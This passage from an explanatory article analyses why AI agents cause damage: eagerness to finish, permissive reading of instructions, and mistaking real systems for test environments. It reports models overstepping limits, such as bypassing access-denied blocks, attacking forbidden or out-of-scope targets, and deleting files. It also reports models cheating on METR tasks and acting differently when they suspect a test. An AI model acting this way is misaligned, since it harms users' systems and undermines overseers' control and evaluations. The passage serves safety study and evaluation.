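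Reinforcement learning could weaken caution that a model picked up from text. In the psychology experiments described earlier, people who had read the odds of a loss became more willing to gamble after a few rounds of experience. A model might likewise read many warnings about deletion and then make a huge number of attempts in which careless deletion is not penalized.

Training without a penalty for accidents doesn't necessarily make a model less cautious. If careful and careless attempts receive the same scores, the algorithm favours neither. Training discourages caution when it lowers the score, for example because the model runs out of time or stops to ask a question that nobody in the sandbox will answer. A sandbox with generous time limits and a simulated user who replies might therefore preserve caution even without a penalty for damage.

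Models also learn mixed habits from text, which contains advice to make backups but also many examples of people using dangerous commands without harm. And a model may know that a command deletes a folder, but it has to look inside to find out whether the folder contains the only copy of somebody's thesis.

### Eagerness to finish

OpenAI blames much of the misbehaviour on overeagerness to complete the task. It suspects that Sol caused more trouble than GPT-5.5 partly because Sol was more persistent at the highest reasoning settings, and reports that the effect can be stronger when a prompt emphasises persistence.

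Sol also showed this eagerness in outside tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Sol broke the rules or exploited loopholes more than any public model it had tested. Transformer reports that Sol had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, and that counting it as success raised this length to more than 270 hours.

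Anthropic has reported similar behaviour in Claude Mythos Preview. According to hugobowne's *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, Anthropic calls behaviour "reckless" when a model ignores common-sense or stated safety limits while pursuing a user's goal. Anthropic considered this model its best aligned so far but also its riskiest, partly because a more capable model can do more damage and people tend to supervise it less. A model can therefore weigh harm better than earlier models and still cause more harm in total.

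Eagerness should matter most when something blocks the task. OpenAI tested whether models would look for a way around an obstacle such as an access-denied message. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol did so in 64% of attempts and Astra in 19%. Most of the situations were low-stakes. Eagerness also fits the virtual machine case, in which Sol couldn't find its targets and chose substitutes. It explains the HOME deletions less well, because nothing in Sottiaux's account suggests the model was trying to get past an obstacle.

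Eagerness to finish a task and a tendency to treat accidents as minor can both lower the weight an agent gives to harm. Training that rewards finishing and never penalizes damage encourages both. A prompt that stresses persistence may also shift the balance toward finishing the task, without further training.

OpenAI has some evidence that penalties help. In another test, it gave models extremely difficult hacking problems and placed an easier but forbidden target nearby. OpenAI built the test after problems of this kind led to an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Sol made a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of attempts, and Astra never did.

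OpenAI had not trained Astra on this situation, but it had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. Astra may therefore have learned a general lesson, whereas GPT-5.3-Codex seems not to have learned one from the simulated user. To establish that the penalties were responsible, OpenAI would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the penalties and one without.

### Permissive reading of instructions

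OpenAI's other explanation is that models assume an action is allowed unless someone has clearly forbidden it. This is often safe in a sandbox, where the model can use whatever it finds and nobody objects afterwards. But on a company's computers, permission to delete one machine doesn't imply permission to delete another.

If this explanation is right, clearer instructions should help a lot. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra on simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra sometimes attacked open-source projects outside the exercise, for example by trying to slip malicious code into them. It went out of bounds in 60 of 499 attempts (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly.

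The effect of the confirmation policy on Sol supports the same conclusion. But users can't list everything an agent should leave alone, partly because they can't foresee every disaster. Explicit rules therefore work best for familiar dangers, while safety from unfamiliar ones still depends on how the model treats actions that nobody has mentioned.

Astra often tried to get the user's approval in these exercises, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some of these cases, it had already recognised in its reasoning that the messages were automated.

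### Mistaking a real system for a toy

A model may also do damage because it mistakes a real environment for a toy one, which OpenAI suggests can lead to careless behaviour. An agent trained only in sandboxes might make this mistake because the belief was always correct during training.

Such a belief reduces the effective harm weight even if the model would take real damage seriously. Suppose a model would give up 0.5 of a task's score to avoid deleting real files. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that the files are real, it would give up only 0.05. Raising the penalty in training would make up for some of this, but it might be better to help the model recognise a real system, or to train it to act as if every system were real.

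The Institute's tests show how hard this effect is to measure. Astra often considered that its environment might be simulated, and it sometimes spotted real flaws in the simulation. If it attacks only targets it correctly judges to be fake, the tests reveal little about what it would do on the real internet. But the Institute notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other companies wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated and then exceeded their assigned limits.

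The same uncertainty affects the good results. In the replayed coding sessions, Astra showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model stated this suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags than Sol, so stated suspicion doesn't explain the improvement, though unstated suspicion could still have affected the results.
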